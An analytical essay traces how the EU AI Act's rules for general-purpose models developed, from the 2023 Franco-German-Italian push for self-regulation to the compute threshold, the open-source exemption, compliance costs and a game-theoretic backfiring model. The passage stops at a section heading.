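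Meyer (2023), in *Europe's quest to lead in AI regulation is in serious doubt*, explains that under the proposal the Act would have covered ChatGPT, the application, but not GPT-4, the model behind it. The builder of the hiring tool would have kept all its duties as a high-risk provider. It could have expected a model card from the model's maker. Such a card is useful for choosing a model but probably too general to explain why the tool gives low scores to one group of applicants.

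### The governments' motives

Volker Wissing, Germany's digital minister, explained the country's position to Reuters, saying that Europe had to regulate "the applications and not the technology" to compete in the top AI league. Franziska Brantner, a state secretary in the economy ministry, spoke of balancing opportunities and risks. Germany also had an AI company to protect, Aleph Alpha, whose investors included SAP and Bosch. Meyer describes the government as an enthusiastic champion of the company.

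French and German officials argued that the rules would hurt domestic companies such as Mistral, the IAPP reported, which supports critics' suspicion that the officials wanted to protect these companies. Sifted's *It is up to developers — not builders — to make AI safe* (2023) reported that in October Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, compared the company's models to a programming language and said that the developers who use them were responsible for safety. Two days before the non-paper, Willison (2023) published a statement in which Mensch wrote that "we cannot regulate an engine devoid of usage".

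Cédric O's role attracted the most criticism. According to Meyer, O was leading Mistral's lobbying about a year after leaving President Macron's government. Meyer calls him a cofounder, whereas DT Next's *Europe’s AI ‘champion’ eyes tech giants in US* describes him as an adviser who owned shares in the company. Max Tegmark, the president of the Future of Life Institute, publicly objected that former officeholders should stay out of politics in their old field. O's financial interest and closeness to Macron are documented, but the claim that they decided France's position remains an allegation.

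Bareis (2023) writes in *BigTech's Efforts to Derail the AI Act* that the three governments acted under pressure from Aleph Alpha and Mistral. This is plausible because the non-paper closely matched Mensch's argument. However, the Commission's 2021 proposal rested on the same idea, so ministers could have held it without any company's influence.

Italy's motive is the least clear. Reuters quoted two German officials on the agreement but no Italian ones, and no Italian model maker featured in the dispute the way Mistral and Aleph Alpha did.

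MLex's *Mistral AI, Microsoft talks overlapped with lobbying EU AI Act* reported that Mistral had been negotiating a partnership with Microsoft while it lobbied for looser rules. This weakens the claim that looser rules would make Europe less dependent on US companies, though it does not prove that Mistral's concerns about the Act were insincere. Bertuzzi (2025) reported that by March 2025, Mensch considered EU regulation "in a workable state" and no longer the biggest problem for European AI.

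The German AI Association (2023), whose 400 members include both makers and users of models, supported the non-paper but didn't want to free makers from all legal duties. It agreed that the Act should focus on high-risk applications, though it also wanted a clear list of minimum requirements for makers, including documentation for downstream companies. It warned that without good documentation, these companies would face liability risks they couldn't manage. They might then buy only from the largest makers, which can afford to promise customers compensation for legal claims, and the European makers that the relief was meant to help could lose customers.

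### The replies

The Parliament refused the proposal. Voss wrote that even minimum standards for self-regulation would have to cover transparency, cybersecurity and information duties, which the Parliament was already asking for. An unnamed parliamentary official told Euractiv that the non-paper was "a declaration of war". The Commission offered a compromise text, but on 27 November another technical meeting ended without progress on foundation models, according to Agence Europe's *‘AI Act’, European co-legislators still looking for solutions to break deadlock*.

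Davies (2023), in *The new EU AI Act is under threat from lobbyists*, reports that researchers wrote to the leaders of the three countries on 26 November, warning that companies regulating themselves might put profits before public safety. Bareis recounts that two days later, AI experts told the German government that people would regard a weakened or failed Act as "a historic failure". In its *Offener Brief zur Haltung Deutschlands zur geplanten KI-Grundverordnung*, Netzwerk Autorenrechte, on behalf of 15 associations of authors and translators, criticised Germany for abandoning an earlier consensus on information duties for developers.

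Researchers were divided. Hahn's *Top researchers on the AI Act* describes an open letter organised by LAION, a non-profit that publishes AI training data, in which scientists and entrepreneurs asked the Parliament for moderate rules. They feared for the freedom of research and Europe's ability to keep up with countries that regulate less.

Davies also cites a YouGov poll of 1,000 people in France, Germany, Italy and Spain, in which more than two-thirds supported regulating foundation models. Control AI, which commissioned the poll, campaigns for such regulation, and respondents did not have to weigh any drawbacks against the benefits.

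The most practical objection was that a code without sanctions binds only those who choose to follow it. The Future of Life Institute's *Protect the EU AI Act* notes that the Commission could do nothing when the social network X left the EU's code of practice on disinformation. The institute adds that model cards had been widely used since Google researchers introduced them in 2019, and that they rely on developers' own assessments. Bareis asks how a rule can be mandatory if nobody enforces it.

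Bareis goes too far in writing that the proposal had no external check and no way to impose sanctions. The governance body could have checked the cards, and sanctions were possible, but only after a company had repeatedly broken the code, officials had assessed the failures, and lawmakers had created a penalty. A company could have expected several years without a fine. If The Decoder's description is right, a company that never signed the code could not have broken it at all. Publicity might have influenced makers that sell to cautious banks and hospitals, but it would have had less effect on a company that customers could not easily avoid. The record of voluntary commitments after 2023 is a better test than either side had at the time.

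### Does the risk lie in the application?

The three governments were partly right, since many faults in a hiring tool originate with its builder or the employer using it. Bitkom supported the non-paper. It argued that a model's size does not determine its risk, and that a model's maker cannot predict or fully prevent the effects of other companies' applications.

But a fault in the model can reach every hiring tool built on it, and makers know about some faults in advance. According to the OECD essay, over 60 per cent of websites are in English, and OpenAI knew of language biases in GPT-4's training data. Bitkom's point does not resolve this problem, because Article 28b required makers to deal only with reasonably foreseeable risks, and a bias the maker already knows about is foreseeable.

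Dangerous capabilities, by contrast, may be usable without any application built on the model. The Future of Life Institute cites instructions for making malware, weapons or pathogens as examples. Someone who wants such instructions can ask the model directly, without registering as the provider of a high-risk system. The model's maker can test for these capabilities before release, train the model to refuse, or restrict access.

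Mensch replied that governments don't regulate the programming language C just because someone can write malware in it. Instead, he said, they ban malware and strengthen networks. Those measures are still necessary when language models exist, but the comparison omits that a capable model, unlike C, may explain how to carry out an attack and write the code. How much this adds to what a criminal could find in a textbook or online has to be measured, and the institute's statement contained no test results. A model too weak to provide real help poses little of this danger, which is a good argument against requiring the same tests of every maker.

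Other effects occur before anyone uses the model. Training consumes energy, and a developer copies protected works when it assembles the training data. Regulating hiring tools or medical devices does not address either effect.

The claim that risk lies in the application is therefore a better argument for a narrower Article 28b than for a code of conduct. Duties to examine training data and inform builders make sense for any model that many companies build on, even a fairly weak one, but testing for dangerous capabilities makes sense mainly for the strongest models. The duty to protect democracy and the rule of law is much harder to justify for a small maker, which may not know who its customers are or what they are building.

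## December 2023 to 2024: Two tiers of duties and a computing threshold

The negotiators ended the dispute in December 2023 with a compromise. Every maker of a general-purpose model would have a few duties, mostly about transparency, and makers of the most capable models would have further duties about safety. Training compute would largely determine which models counted as the most capable. The Spanish presidency had proposed the idea to the other governments in October, but most of the details changed before the deal.

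### Three drafts in seven weeks

The presidency set out its ideas on 17 October in the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023). Makers of all foundation models would have to document the model and its training, evaluate it with standardised tests, inform the companies that build on it and let those companies test it. Makers of "very capable" models would also need a system to assess and reduce risks. Outside testers would regularly attack these models to find weaknesses (red-teaming), and independent auditors would check compliance.

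The presidency wanted separate duties for general-purpose systems "used at scale", provisionally defined as those with 10,000 registered business users or 45 million registered end users. Their makers would have had to manage risks and let outsiders test the systems, even if the underlying model was ordinary.

A model was "very capable" if its abilities went beyond the state of the art and might not yet be fully understood. Because such abilities could not be reliably predicted or measured, compute would serve as a proxy. The presidency suggested setting the compute threshold at the level expected for the best models of 2024 and 2025.

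France, Germany and Italy circulated their call for self-regulation a month later. In a second Council of the European Union note with the same title (2023), dated 28 November, the presidency assured the governments that its new text contained "only very limited obligations". It had removed the outside testers, the audits and the builders' right to test. A model would count as posing systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁶ FLOP (a 1 followed by 26 zeros), or if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU had access to it. The maker of such a model would have to assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against attacks. But every maker, however small, would still have to evaluate its model by state-of-the-art methods.

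The November text also kept part of the Council's Article 4b. If an employer could use a general-purpose system directly for even one high-risk purpose, the system's maker would have had to list such uses and meet an adapted version of the high-risk requirements. The final Act has no such rule.

By 6 December, the *Compromise proposal on general purpose AI models/general purpose AI systems* had lowered the threshold to 10²⁵ FLOP and required evaluation only of models with systemic risk. Makers of those models would also have to run adversarial tests on them and report the models' energy use. The number of business users became one of several factors for the Commission to consider. The Commission would change the threshold by delegated act instead of implementing act, so the Parliament could veto a change.

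| | 17 October note | 28 November draft | 6 December draft | Final Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Compute threshold** | Level expected of the best models of 2024 and 2025 | 10²⁶ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP |
| **10,000 business users** | Extra duties for the system | Model presumed to have the reach that brings the extra duties | One factor in a Commission decision | One factor in a Commission decision |
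| **Who must evaluate** | Every maker | Every maker | Makers of models with systemic risk | Makers of models with systemic risk |
| **Attack testing** | By vetted outsiders | Not required | Required, but the maker may do it | Required, but the maker may do it |
| **Open-source models** | No exemption | Governments asked whether they could accept one | Exempt from most duties unless they pose systemic risk | Exempt from some duties unless they pose systemic risk |

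### Why the threshold fell

None of these documents explains the change from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵. *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act*, an analysis of the provisional deal, reports that the negotiators discussed values from 10²¹ to 10²⁶. It traces 10²⁶ to a prominent paper of July 2023, which gave that number as an example of a simple threshold for dangerous capabilities. The US government used the same number in its October 2023 executive order on AI. The law firm Morrison Foerster pointed out in *Interpreting the EU’s Political Agreement on the AI Act* that the EU's figure was lower.

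The most likely explanation is that a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP would have covered no existing model. The research organisation Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP and training Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra took 5 × 10²⁵. Under the November draft this might not have mattered much, because GPT-4 probably had more than 10,000 business users in the EU. Once the drafters had downgraded the user test, a threshold of 10²⁶ would have left the upper tier empty until the Commission designated a model or a developer trained a larger one. The lower threshold also made it easier for the Parliament to accept that most makers would no longer have to evaluate their models. This is an inference from the order of the drafts, and no negotiator has confirmed it on the record.

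The governments that had opposed binding rules responded cautiously. France's digital minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, promised to "carefully analyse the compromise" and ensure that Europe could still develop its own AI, according to Manila Bulletin's *EU strikes deal on landmark AI law* (2023).

### What every maker must do, and what a few must add

Article 53 of the final Act applies to every general-purpose model. The maker must keep technical documentation of the model's design, training data, compute, energy use and evaluation results, and give it to the AI Office or a national authority on request. It must tell builders enough about the model's abilities and limits for them to meet their own duties. It must also have a copyright policy that respects authors' and publishers' opt-outs from text and data mining, and publish a summary of the training content. A maker outside the EU must appoint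 a representative inside it (Article 54).

Article 55 adds duties for makers of models with systemic risk. They must:

- evaluate the model by state-of-the-art methods, including attack tests;
- assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level;
- record serious incidents and report them without undue delay;
- protect both the model and the hardware it runs on.

Most of the duties in the Parliament's Article 28b were gone for ordinary makers. In *Statement on the AI Act Trilogue Results*, Hacker (2023), a law professor at the European University Viadrina, called the surviving minimum standards "extremely toothless". He wanted every maker to protect its model against attacks, red-team it and have a system for preventing illegal output.

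The hiring tool example supports much of this criticism. The tool's builder can learn from the maker what kinds of data went into the model and where they came from. But if the model is below the threshold, Article 53 doesn't require the maker to find out whether the model treats applicants from different language backgrounds equally. The maker must describe its methods for detecting bias "where applicable", so a maker without such methods has little to describe. "Toothless" is still too strong, because the builder has gained a legal right to information that the Commission can enforce with fines. Under the three governments' plan, the builder would have had a model card instead.

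### How a model enters the upper tier

Under Article 51, a model enters the upper tier if it has "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The law presumes that a model has them once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP. The Commission may also designate a model with equivalent capabilities or impact, either on its own initiative or after a warning from a panel of independent scientists. The criteria include the model's size, the quality of its data, its test results and its number of users.

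A maker must notify the Commission within two weeks after its model crosses the threshold, or after it becomes clear that the model will. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*, the notification must include the compute estimate and the method behind it. The maker can argue at the same time that its model exceptionally poses no systemic risk, for instance with benchmark results, but the extra duties apply while the Commission considers the case. Six months after a designation, the maker can ask for a reassessment, and if that fails, it can ask again six months later.

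*Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* compares this right of rebuttal to the one in the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for the largest online companies. Under the Digital Services Act, by contrast, a platform that disputes its status has to go to court. The paper predicts that makers will use the right often because the AI Act's definitions are circular. The Act defines systemic risk as a risk specific to high-impact capabilities, and defines those as whatever capabilities the most advanced models have.

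The December changes also left a gap. A maker whose model stays under 10²⁵ FLOP must still notify the Commission if the model has high-impact capabilities, but it no longer has a duty to run the evaluation that would reveal them. The European Commission's *General FAQ* calls this notification route the "compute threshold condition", which suggests the Commission expects the threshold to trigger most notifications. Identifying a high-impact model below the threshold then depends largely on the scientific panel or the Commission noticing it.

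### The open-source exemption

A maker that publishes its model under a free and open-source licence does not have to keep the technical documentation, inform builders or appoint a representative. The licence must allow anyone to use, change and pass on the model, and the maker must publish its parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), its architecture and information on how to use it. Under the recitals, the exemption does not cover models that the maker charges for or otherwise monetises.

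The copyright policy and the summary of training content remain compulsory. This makes sense, because people can't tell from a published model what its maker trained it on. The exemption does not apply to models that pose systemic risk. Anyone can download Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, but it is above the threshold, so Meta could not rely on the exemption for it, whatever the licence allowed.

Under the exemption, the builder of the hiring tool is no longer entitled to information from the maker under Article 53. Article 25 still requires the two to agree in writing on the help the maker will provide, but it is unclear how a builder would enforce that against a maker it has never dealt with.

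Hacker objected to the exemption because users who download a model can easily remove its safety training. Hacker wanted the minimum standards to apply to open models from 10²⁴ FLOP and recommended banning the open release of high-performing models at around 10²³. The concern about removable safeguards is sound, but 10²³ FLOP is too low a threshold for a ban. Training even a 7-billion-parameter model, small enough to run on a good laptop, can take that much computation, and a model of that size is unlikely to be much help in building a weapon. *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* criticizes the negotiators for not setting separate rules for the many degrees of openness makers can choose, including staged releases and access for approved users only.

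### Model duties beside high-risk duties

| | Provider of a high-risk system | Maker of any general-purpose model | Added for models with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Risk management** | For as long as the system is in use | None | For systemic risks |
| **Training and test data** | Must be suitable and checked for bias | Describe and summarise | Nothing further |
| **Accuracy and testing** | Suitable level, with tests to show it | Document evaluation results | Evaluation and attack tests |
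| **Cybersecurity** | Required | None | Required for model and hardware |
| **Documentation** | Required | Required, unless open source | More detail on tests and design |
| **Information for the next company** | Instructions for the employer | Abilities and limits, for builders, unless open source | No open-source exemption |
| **Logging and human oversight** | Required | None | None |
| **Check before release** | Conformity assessment | None | None, but the maker must notify the Commission |
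| **Quality management system** | Required | None | None |
| **Public register** | Provider registers most systems | None | Commission publishes a list of models |
| **Serious incidents** | Report | None | Report |
| **Copyright** | None | Policy and public summary | Nothing further |
| **Maximum fine** | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover | The same |

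Model duties are lighter in almost every row. Some of this difference is harmless, since logging and human oversight belong with the builder. The reductions that matter are in data, accuracy and security. The maker has the most control over these, and the French text of 2022 had placed duties on it there. However, a maker can no longer avoid its duties by being small or by excluding high-risk uses.

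The base-tier duties seem heavier when compared with those for an ordinary AI system. When it proposed the Act, the Commission estimated that 85 per cent of AI systems would face no requirements (European Commission, 2025). Even if people use a general-purpose model only to write birthday poems, it still needs documentation and a copyright policy.

Small model makers get no reduction in the maximum fine. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reports that since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine model makers up to 3 per cent of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. National authorities can impose the same maximum on the provider of a high-risk system, but under the 2024 text the lower amount applies if that provider is a small or medium-sized company. A company with a turnover of €10 million therefore faces a maximum fine of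 €300,000 for a faulty hiring tool and €15 million for a breach of the model rules. The Commission must set proportionate fines, so a small maker is unlikely to pay close to the maximum.

Risk management in the upper tier covers only risks "specific to" high-impact capabilities. *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* notes that OpenAI had already seen most of the risks listed on GPT-4's safety card in smaller models. On a strict reading, a tendency to unfairly mark down some applicants would not count, since weaker models have it too. However, the recitals list harmful bias and discrimination among systemic risks.

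Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, argue that the strict reading misinterprets systemic risk. In finance, a risk is systemic when one failure spreads through connected institutions, no matter how sophisticated the first bank to fail is. By analogy, a biased model used in hundreds of products could distort hiring and lending at the same time without being especially advanced. This is a strong argument for regulating widely used models, and it supports the user test that the drafters downgraded.

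### Calculating a model's training compute

A maker chooses how many parameters a model has and how many tokens (words or pieces of words) it will learn from, and can estimate the training compute from those two numbers.

compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, to produce a prediction. It needs about four more to work out how to correct each parameter. If a model uses only some of its parameters for each token, only the ones it uses are counted.

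Take a model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, about the size of Meta's Llama 3 70B:

6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

This is under the threshold. The same model would cross it at about 24 trillion tokens. Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (405 × 10⁹) × (15.6 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP

The larger model's training compute is nearly four times the threshold. The formula covers only the main training run, but the Act counts cumulative compute, including later fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data. A maker whose result is slightly below 10²⁵ therefore has to add this other compute to determine whether its model crosses the threshold.

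Outsiders have a harder time, since many makers publish neither number. Epoch AI often has to estimate a model's compute from its test scores. When it checked this method on models whose true compute it knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. For the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3, the method gave 2 × 10²⁵, which would have wrongly put the model above the threshold. The Commission can demand the real figures, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that these are self-reported too.

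### What compute catches and what it misses

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) defends compute as an indirect but objective measure that lets regulators step in early. Training a large model requires planning and reserving hardware, so makers should know before they finish that they will pass the threshold, as the law firm Pinsent Masons explains with reference to the recitals. Makers can then prepare their safety tests before anyone uses the model. A user count is available only after release. Makers may also disagree with the Commission about what a benchmark shows, whereas a compute figure of 3.8 × 10²⁵ is clearly above a threshold of 10²⁵.

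But developers keep getting better results from the same amount of compute. In its analysis of the deal, *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* predicted that a fixed threshold would become less useful over time, because smaller models trained on more and better data could already beat larger ones. Epoch AI's method overestimated the compute of Llama 3 70B because the model scored like one trained with three times as much. It also overestimated the compute of the Chinese model Qwen-2.5 72B, which took 7.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train but performed like a model trained with 1.5 × 10²⁵. Both models are below the legal threshold but, at least on these tests, performed like models above it.

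Distillation widens the gap because a small model trained on a large model's answers acquires some of the large model's abilities for a fraction of the compute. The recitals count the compute used to generate synthetic training data, but do not mention the far larger amount used to train the large model.

Some models are dangerous in only one field. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) discusses a protein-design model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP, a tenth of the threshold. It argues that the Commission could designate the model anyway, partly because of its unusual inputs and outputs, and the Act's criteria mention biological sequences. But the Commission can designate only general-purpose models, and the more specialised a biology model is, the more easily its maker can argue that the whole chapter does not apply.

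The threshold also excludes compute spent when a model is used. Since OpenAI released o1 in 2024, many models have worked through problems at length before answering, and they usually do better with more time. For this reason, Epoch AI did not try to infer o1's training compute from its scores. A company can therefore make its product more capable without increasing the training compute that the law counts. *Beyond Training* (2026) compares the existing training-compute rules and finds none that attaches a duty to compute spent during use. Such a duty would be awkward to write because customers decide how long a model works on their problems, and the maker of a downloadable model cannot see what they do.

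The threshold can also err in the other direction. Hacker and colleagues warn that it may burden makers of large models that few institutions rely on, while missing small models that critical infrastructure depends on. The first mistake is less serious because the maker can present evidence and ask for an exception, whereas nobody has a similar incentive to report a model that the threshold missed.

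Compute is therefore a reasonable way to decide who must test a model first, even though it measures the model's danger poorly. Combining the compute threshold with designation was sensible, but designation would work better if makers of models somewhat below the threshold also had to run a basic evaluation and submit the results.

### More models above the line, and pressure to move it

In December 2023 Hacker could name only GPT-4, possibly Gemini and perhaps one or two other models above the threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. Epoch AI has since counted 33 models from 12 developers that exceed it, and could not rule out that another 22 also do. The newest models on its list date from mid-2025, so the actual number is now higher. The list includes two models by Mistral, the company that France had hoped to spare, although the first is only just above the threshold, at an estimated 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

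Only two of the 33 models have estimates above 10²⁶: xAI's Grok-3 (4.6 × 10²⁶) and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 (a more speculative 1.5 × 10²⁶). Several others have no numerical estimate. Grok-3, released in February 2025, was the first to pass that mark, according to a separate projection by Epoch AI. If the trend continued, there would be about 30 such models by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. The November draft's threshold would have covered almost no models when the model duties began to apply in August 2025, and might cover dozens today.

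The European Commission may raise or lower the threshold and has said that it could also add new thresholds. Its Joint Research Centre has been studying the question. The Act provides no formula for an update, and *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* notes that nobody has settled how experts would choose a new number. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites a recommendation to raise the threshold to 10²⁶ and review it regularly.

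Whether the threshold should rise depends on what the upper tier is for. The Act's definition refers to the *most advanced* models, and a model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP is no longer among them. If the purpose is to monitor the most advanced models, where surprises are most likely, the threshold should rise as those models advance. But a model that can help someone make a pathogen doesn't become safer because a better one exists. Makers now get more capability from the same amount of computing, so a model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP today is probably more dangerous than GPT-4 was in 2023. That is a reason to keep the threshold where it is or even lower it. Raising it would lighten makers' duties considerably, because they would no longer have safety duties for most of the models on Epoch AI's list, including both of Mistral's, unless the Commission designated those models one by one.

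In April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that experts and EU governments had urged an update to the threshold, but that the Commission had not committed to one. Bertuzzi expected tens of models to cross the threshold in the following months. In September, *Beyond Training* still listed 10²⁵ FLOP as the threshold in force.

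## 2024 to 2026: The competitiveness case for relief and the evidence on cost and safety

In September 2024, little more than a month after the AI Act came into force, Mario Draghi's report *The future of European competitiveness* gave prominent support to the case for regulatory relief. Commission President Ursula von der Leyen had asked Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank, how Europe could become more competitive. The report described a continent under pressure from slowing productivity, demographic change, high energy costs and stronger global competition. It treated regulation as part of the problem and used the AI Act as an example.

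### Draghi's argument about AI rules

Draghi's general claim was that "excessive regulatory and administrative burden" can make it harder to do business in the EU and weaken its companies (quoted in European Parliamentary Research Service, 2025). More than half of Europe's small and medium-sized companies name regulation and paperwork as their greatest challenge, according to Lawfare's summary. The report calls the barriers "particularly onerous in the tech sector, especially for young companies", in a passage Collison reproduces in *Draghi on Europe*.

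The EU has around 100 laws on technology and more than 270 regulators for digital networks. Draghi objected that many of these laws prescribe business practices in advance to prevent risks that might appear later. His example, Tech Policy Press reports, was the AI Act's extra requirements for general-purpose models above a computing threshold "which some state-of-the-art models already exceed". He added that often only larger companies, many of them from outside the EU, can afford to comply, and that young companies may decide not to operate in the EU.

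Draghi criticised the AI Act without asking the EU to abandon it. According to heise online's *Draghi competition report*, he praised the aims of the Act and of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, but warned that their complexity, overlaps and inconsistencies could hold back European AI. IAPP quotes his recommendation to simplify the GDPR, enforce it uniformly across member states and remove its overlaps with the AI Act.

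The complaint about the threshold is the weaker part of this argument. The negotiators chose 10²⁵ FLOP so that the most capable models would exceed it. In 2024 most of those models belonged to large American companies, with Mistral the main European exception, so the extra duties would fall largely on the competitors Europe was trying to catch. The complaint about overlaps is more convincing. A company that trains a model on personal data has to account for that data to different authorities under two laws. That is a good reason to merge the paperwork, but it is little reason to exempt a maker from testing its model for dangerous capabilities. Draghi could not draw on experience with the model duties, which did not apply until August 2025.

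A year later, at a Commission conference on 16 September 2025, Draghi also asked for a pause to the Act's high-risk rules (Markeviciute, 2025). PPC Land reports that in the same speech he said the GDPR put unnecessary hurdles in the way of European AI developers. The pause would have helped the builder of the hiring tool but left the model maker's duties unchanged. The EU made the same choice when it delayed the high-risk duties in the Digital Omnibus, its 2026 package of amendments.

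Others used Draghi's report to ask for broader relief. ITIF's *Draghi’s Competitiveness Report Shows Why the EU Needs a Pro-Innovation Approach* (2024) argues that lawmakers who think a rule is too onerous for small companies should drop it for large ones too. This has some merit, because exempting small companies rewards them for staying small. But a duty that costs about the same for every company can be too expensive for one with ten employees and a minor expense for one with ten thousand. Whether the duties on general-purpose models are like this depends on what they cost.

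### What compliance costs a model maker

Good figures on compliance costs are scarce. The Future Society, a non-profit that works on AI governance, calculated the costs for general-purpose models during the trilogues in its *EU AI Act Compliance Cost Analysis* (2023). It applied the Parliament's Article 28b, the heaviest set of duties then under discussion, to models trained with between 10²⁴ and 10²⁶ FLOP. Compliance would cost between 0.07 and 1.34 per cent of the total investment in a model. The Future Society called these costs negligible and its assumptions very conservative. The Verfassungsblog estimate of the same month is similar, though it may rest on the same calculation.

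A rough conversion into money is possible. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP and more than $100 million to train. If cost rises in line with compute, a model of 10²⁴ FLOP costs around $5 million and a model of 10²⁶ FLOP around $500 million. Suppose that the highest percentage belongs to the smallest model, as one would expect if many of the costs are fixed:

1.34% × $5 million ≈ $67,000

0.07% × $500 million ≈ $350,000

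The second company spends a hundred times as much on its model but only about five times as much on compliance. On these figures, fixed costs weigh more on small developers. Compliance takes up about 19 times as large a share of the smaller company's investment, but that share is still low. The dollar amounts are probably too low, since total investment also includes staff and experiments.

The calculation stops at 10²⁴ FLOP, and the relative burden should grow quickly for smaller models. A model of 10²³ FLOP would cost about $500,000 on the same scale. If its maker still needed $67,000 for compliance, that would equal 13 per cent of the model's cost. The final Act requires much less of such a maker than Article 28b would have, so the true share is probably smaller, though it is unknown by how much.

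Some estimates of the Act's costs cannot show whether small companies bear a disproportionate share, because of the assumptions behind them. Intellera's *The AI Act* (2022) criticises an earlier impact assessment for treating compliance costs as a fixed proportion of the AI market's value, which rules out a small company bearing a larger share than a big one. Intellera instead modelled a small or medium-sized AI provider with 150 employees, €23.2 million in revenue and €3.4 million a year for AI research and development. At 1.34 per cent, that research budget would yield about €46,000 for compliance, less than many European companies pay for one experienced engineer. The percentage is derived from models that cost millions, so it is a poor guide for such a company. Intellera's example also concerns AI providers in general, whose high-risk duties differ from those of a company that makes a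 model.

The Future Society was not neutral, since the same memo recommended that models trained with 10²⁴ FLOP or more face stricter duties than the trilogue negotiators were considering. Its figures could still be right, and the executives and trade associations who predicted disproportionate costs offered no figures of their own in response.

Instead of disputing the percentages, advocates of relief can make the stronger argument that spending on documents and tests may be the smaller part of the burden. If a maker leads its rivals for a year and legal doubts delay its European release by three months, it loses a quarter of its best selling period there. A cost estimate for one law also leaves out lawyers' time, investors' caution and the combined burden of several digital laws. Even a very small maker risks a fine of up to €15 million, which matters to investors even if the Commission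 is unlikely ever to impose the maximum.

These costs are real, but nobody has measured them well for model makers. That would require data on what companies have spent since August 2025, how long they delayed European releases, and how much of the delay was due to the AI Act rather than the GDPR or competition law. Without such data, nobody can show whether the model duties have seriously damaged European competitiveness or cost next to nothing. The available estimates suggest that the cost is negligible for makers that spend millions on a model, but they leave the question open for the smallest makers.

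### How a weak rule for builders can lower safety

Even duties that cost little may be misplaced. The proposals to regulate only the application, from Slovenia's Article 52a to the three governments' 2023 non-paper, assumed that rules for application builders add safety or at worst do nothing. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) uses a game-theoretic model to show that such rules can reduce safety.

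The game has two companies, a "generalist" that makes the model and a "specialist" that adapts it for a particular use, such as the builder of the hiring tool. A regulator moves first but has no interests of its own. The order of moves is:

1. The regulator announces a minimum level of safety for the maker, the builder or both.
2. The two companies agree on how to divide the revenue.
3. The maker develops the model to some level of safety.
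4. The builder raises the product to its final level of safety, or leaves it where it is.
5. The companies sell the product and divide the revenue.

Either company can also walk away, in which case both earn nothing. In the simplest version safety is a single number, and customers pay more for a safer product. Each company's cost is the square of the safety it adds, so every further step costs more than the last. If *s* is the maker's share of the revenue, the profits are:

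maker's profit = *s* × final safety − (maker's safety)²

builder's profit = (1 − *s*) × final safety − (safety added by the builder)²

If the split is equal, *s* is one half. Without any rule, the builder and the maker each add safety until the next step would cost more than it earns, which happens at 0.25. The product's total safety is then 0.50, and each company earns 0.25 − 0.0625 = 0.1875.

Now the regulator requires the builder, and only the builder, to reach 0.49, just below the product's existing safety level of 0.50. The maker knows the builder must reach 0.49, so it invests nothing. The builder has to do all the work, at a cost of 0.49² = 0.2401. Its half of the revenue is 0.245, so it still makes a tiny profit and stays in the market. The maker receives 0.245 without spending anything, up from the 0.1875 it earned before. Final safety falls to 0.49.

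A lower minimum can do more damage. The table applies the same formulas to several rules, still with an equal split.

| Rule | Maker's safety | Final safety | Maker's profit | Builder's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **None** | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| **Builder must reach 0.38** | 0 | 0.38 | 0.190 | 0.046 |
| **Builder must reach 0.49** | 0 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| **Builder must reach 0.60** | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.297 | 0 |
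| **Maker must reach 0.30** | 0.30 | 0.55 | 0.185 | 0.213 |
| **Maker must reach 0.50, builder 1.00** | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

With an equal split, a minimum between 0.375 and 0.50 for the builder alone makes the product less safe than no rule at all. Below 0.375, the maker prefers to carry on as before. Between 0.50 and 2, the rule works, but the maker takes nearly all the profit. Above 2, neither company can earn anything, so they give up the product, the outcome BusinessEurope warned of in 2022.

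In this example, the model's maker earns more under every rule for the builder than under no rule, and slightly less under a rule for itself, so it might campaign for rules on applications. Both companies earn more under the last row than in a market without rules. Each would gain if both invested more, but neither can trust the other to do so once they have settled the revenue split. A law that binds both solves this problem, which Laufer and colleagues suggest may help explain why companies sometimes ask for regulation.

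They prove that a minimum safety rule for the builder can always backfire in this simple version of the game if the two companies share the revenue. Some minimum below the unregulated level will lower safety. In their own example, the companies can renegotiate the split after the 0.49 rule is set, and the maker's share rises to about 88 per cent while the builder's profit falls to zero. They also solved 49,686 games in which the companies invest in both performance and safety, and found backfiring under all three bargaining methods they tried.

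### The assumptions behind the result

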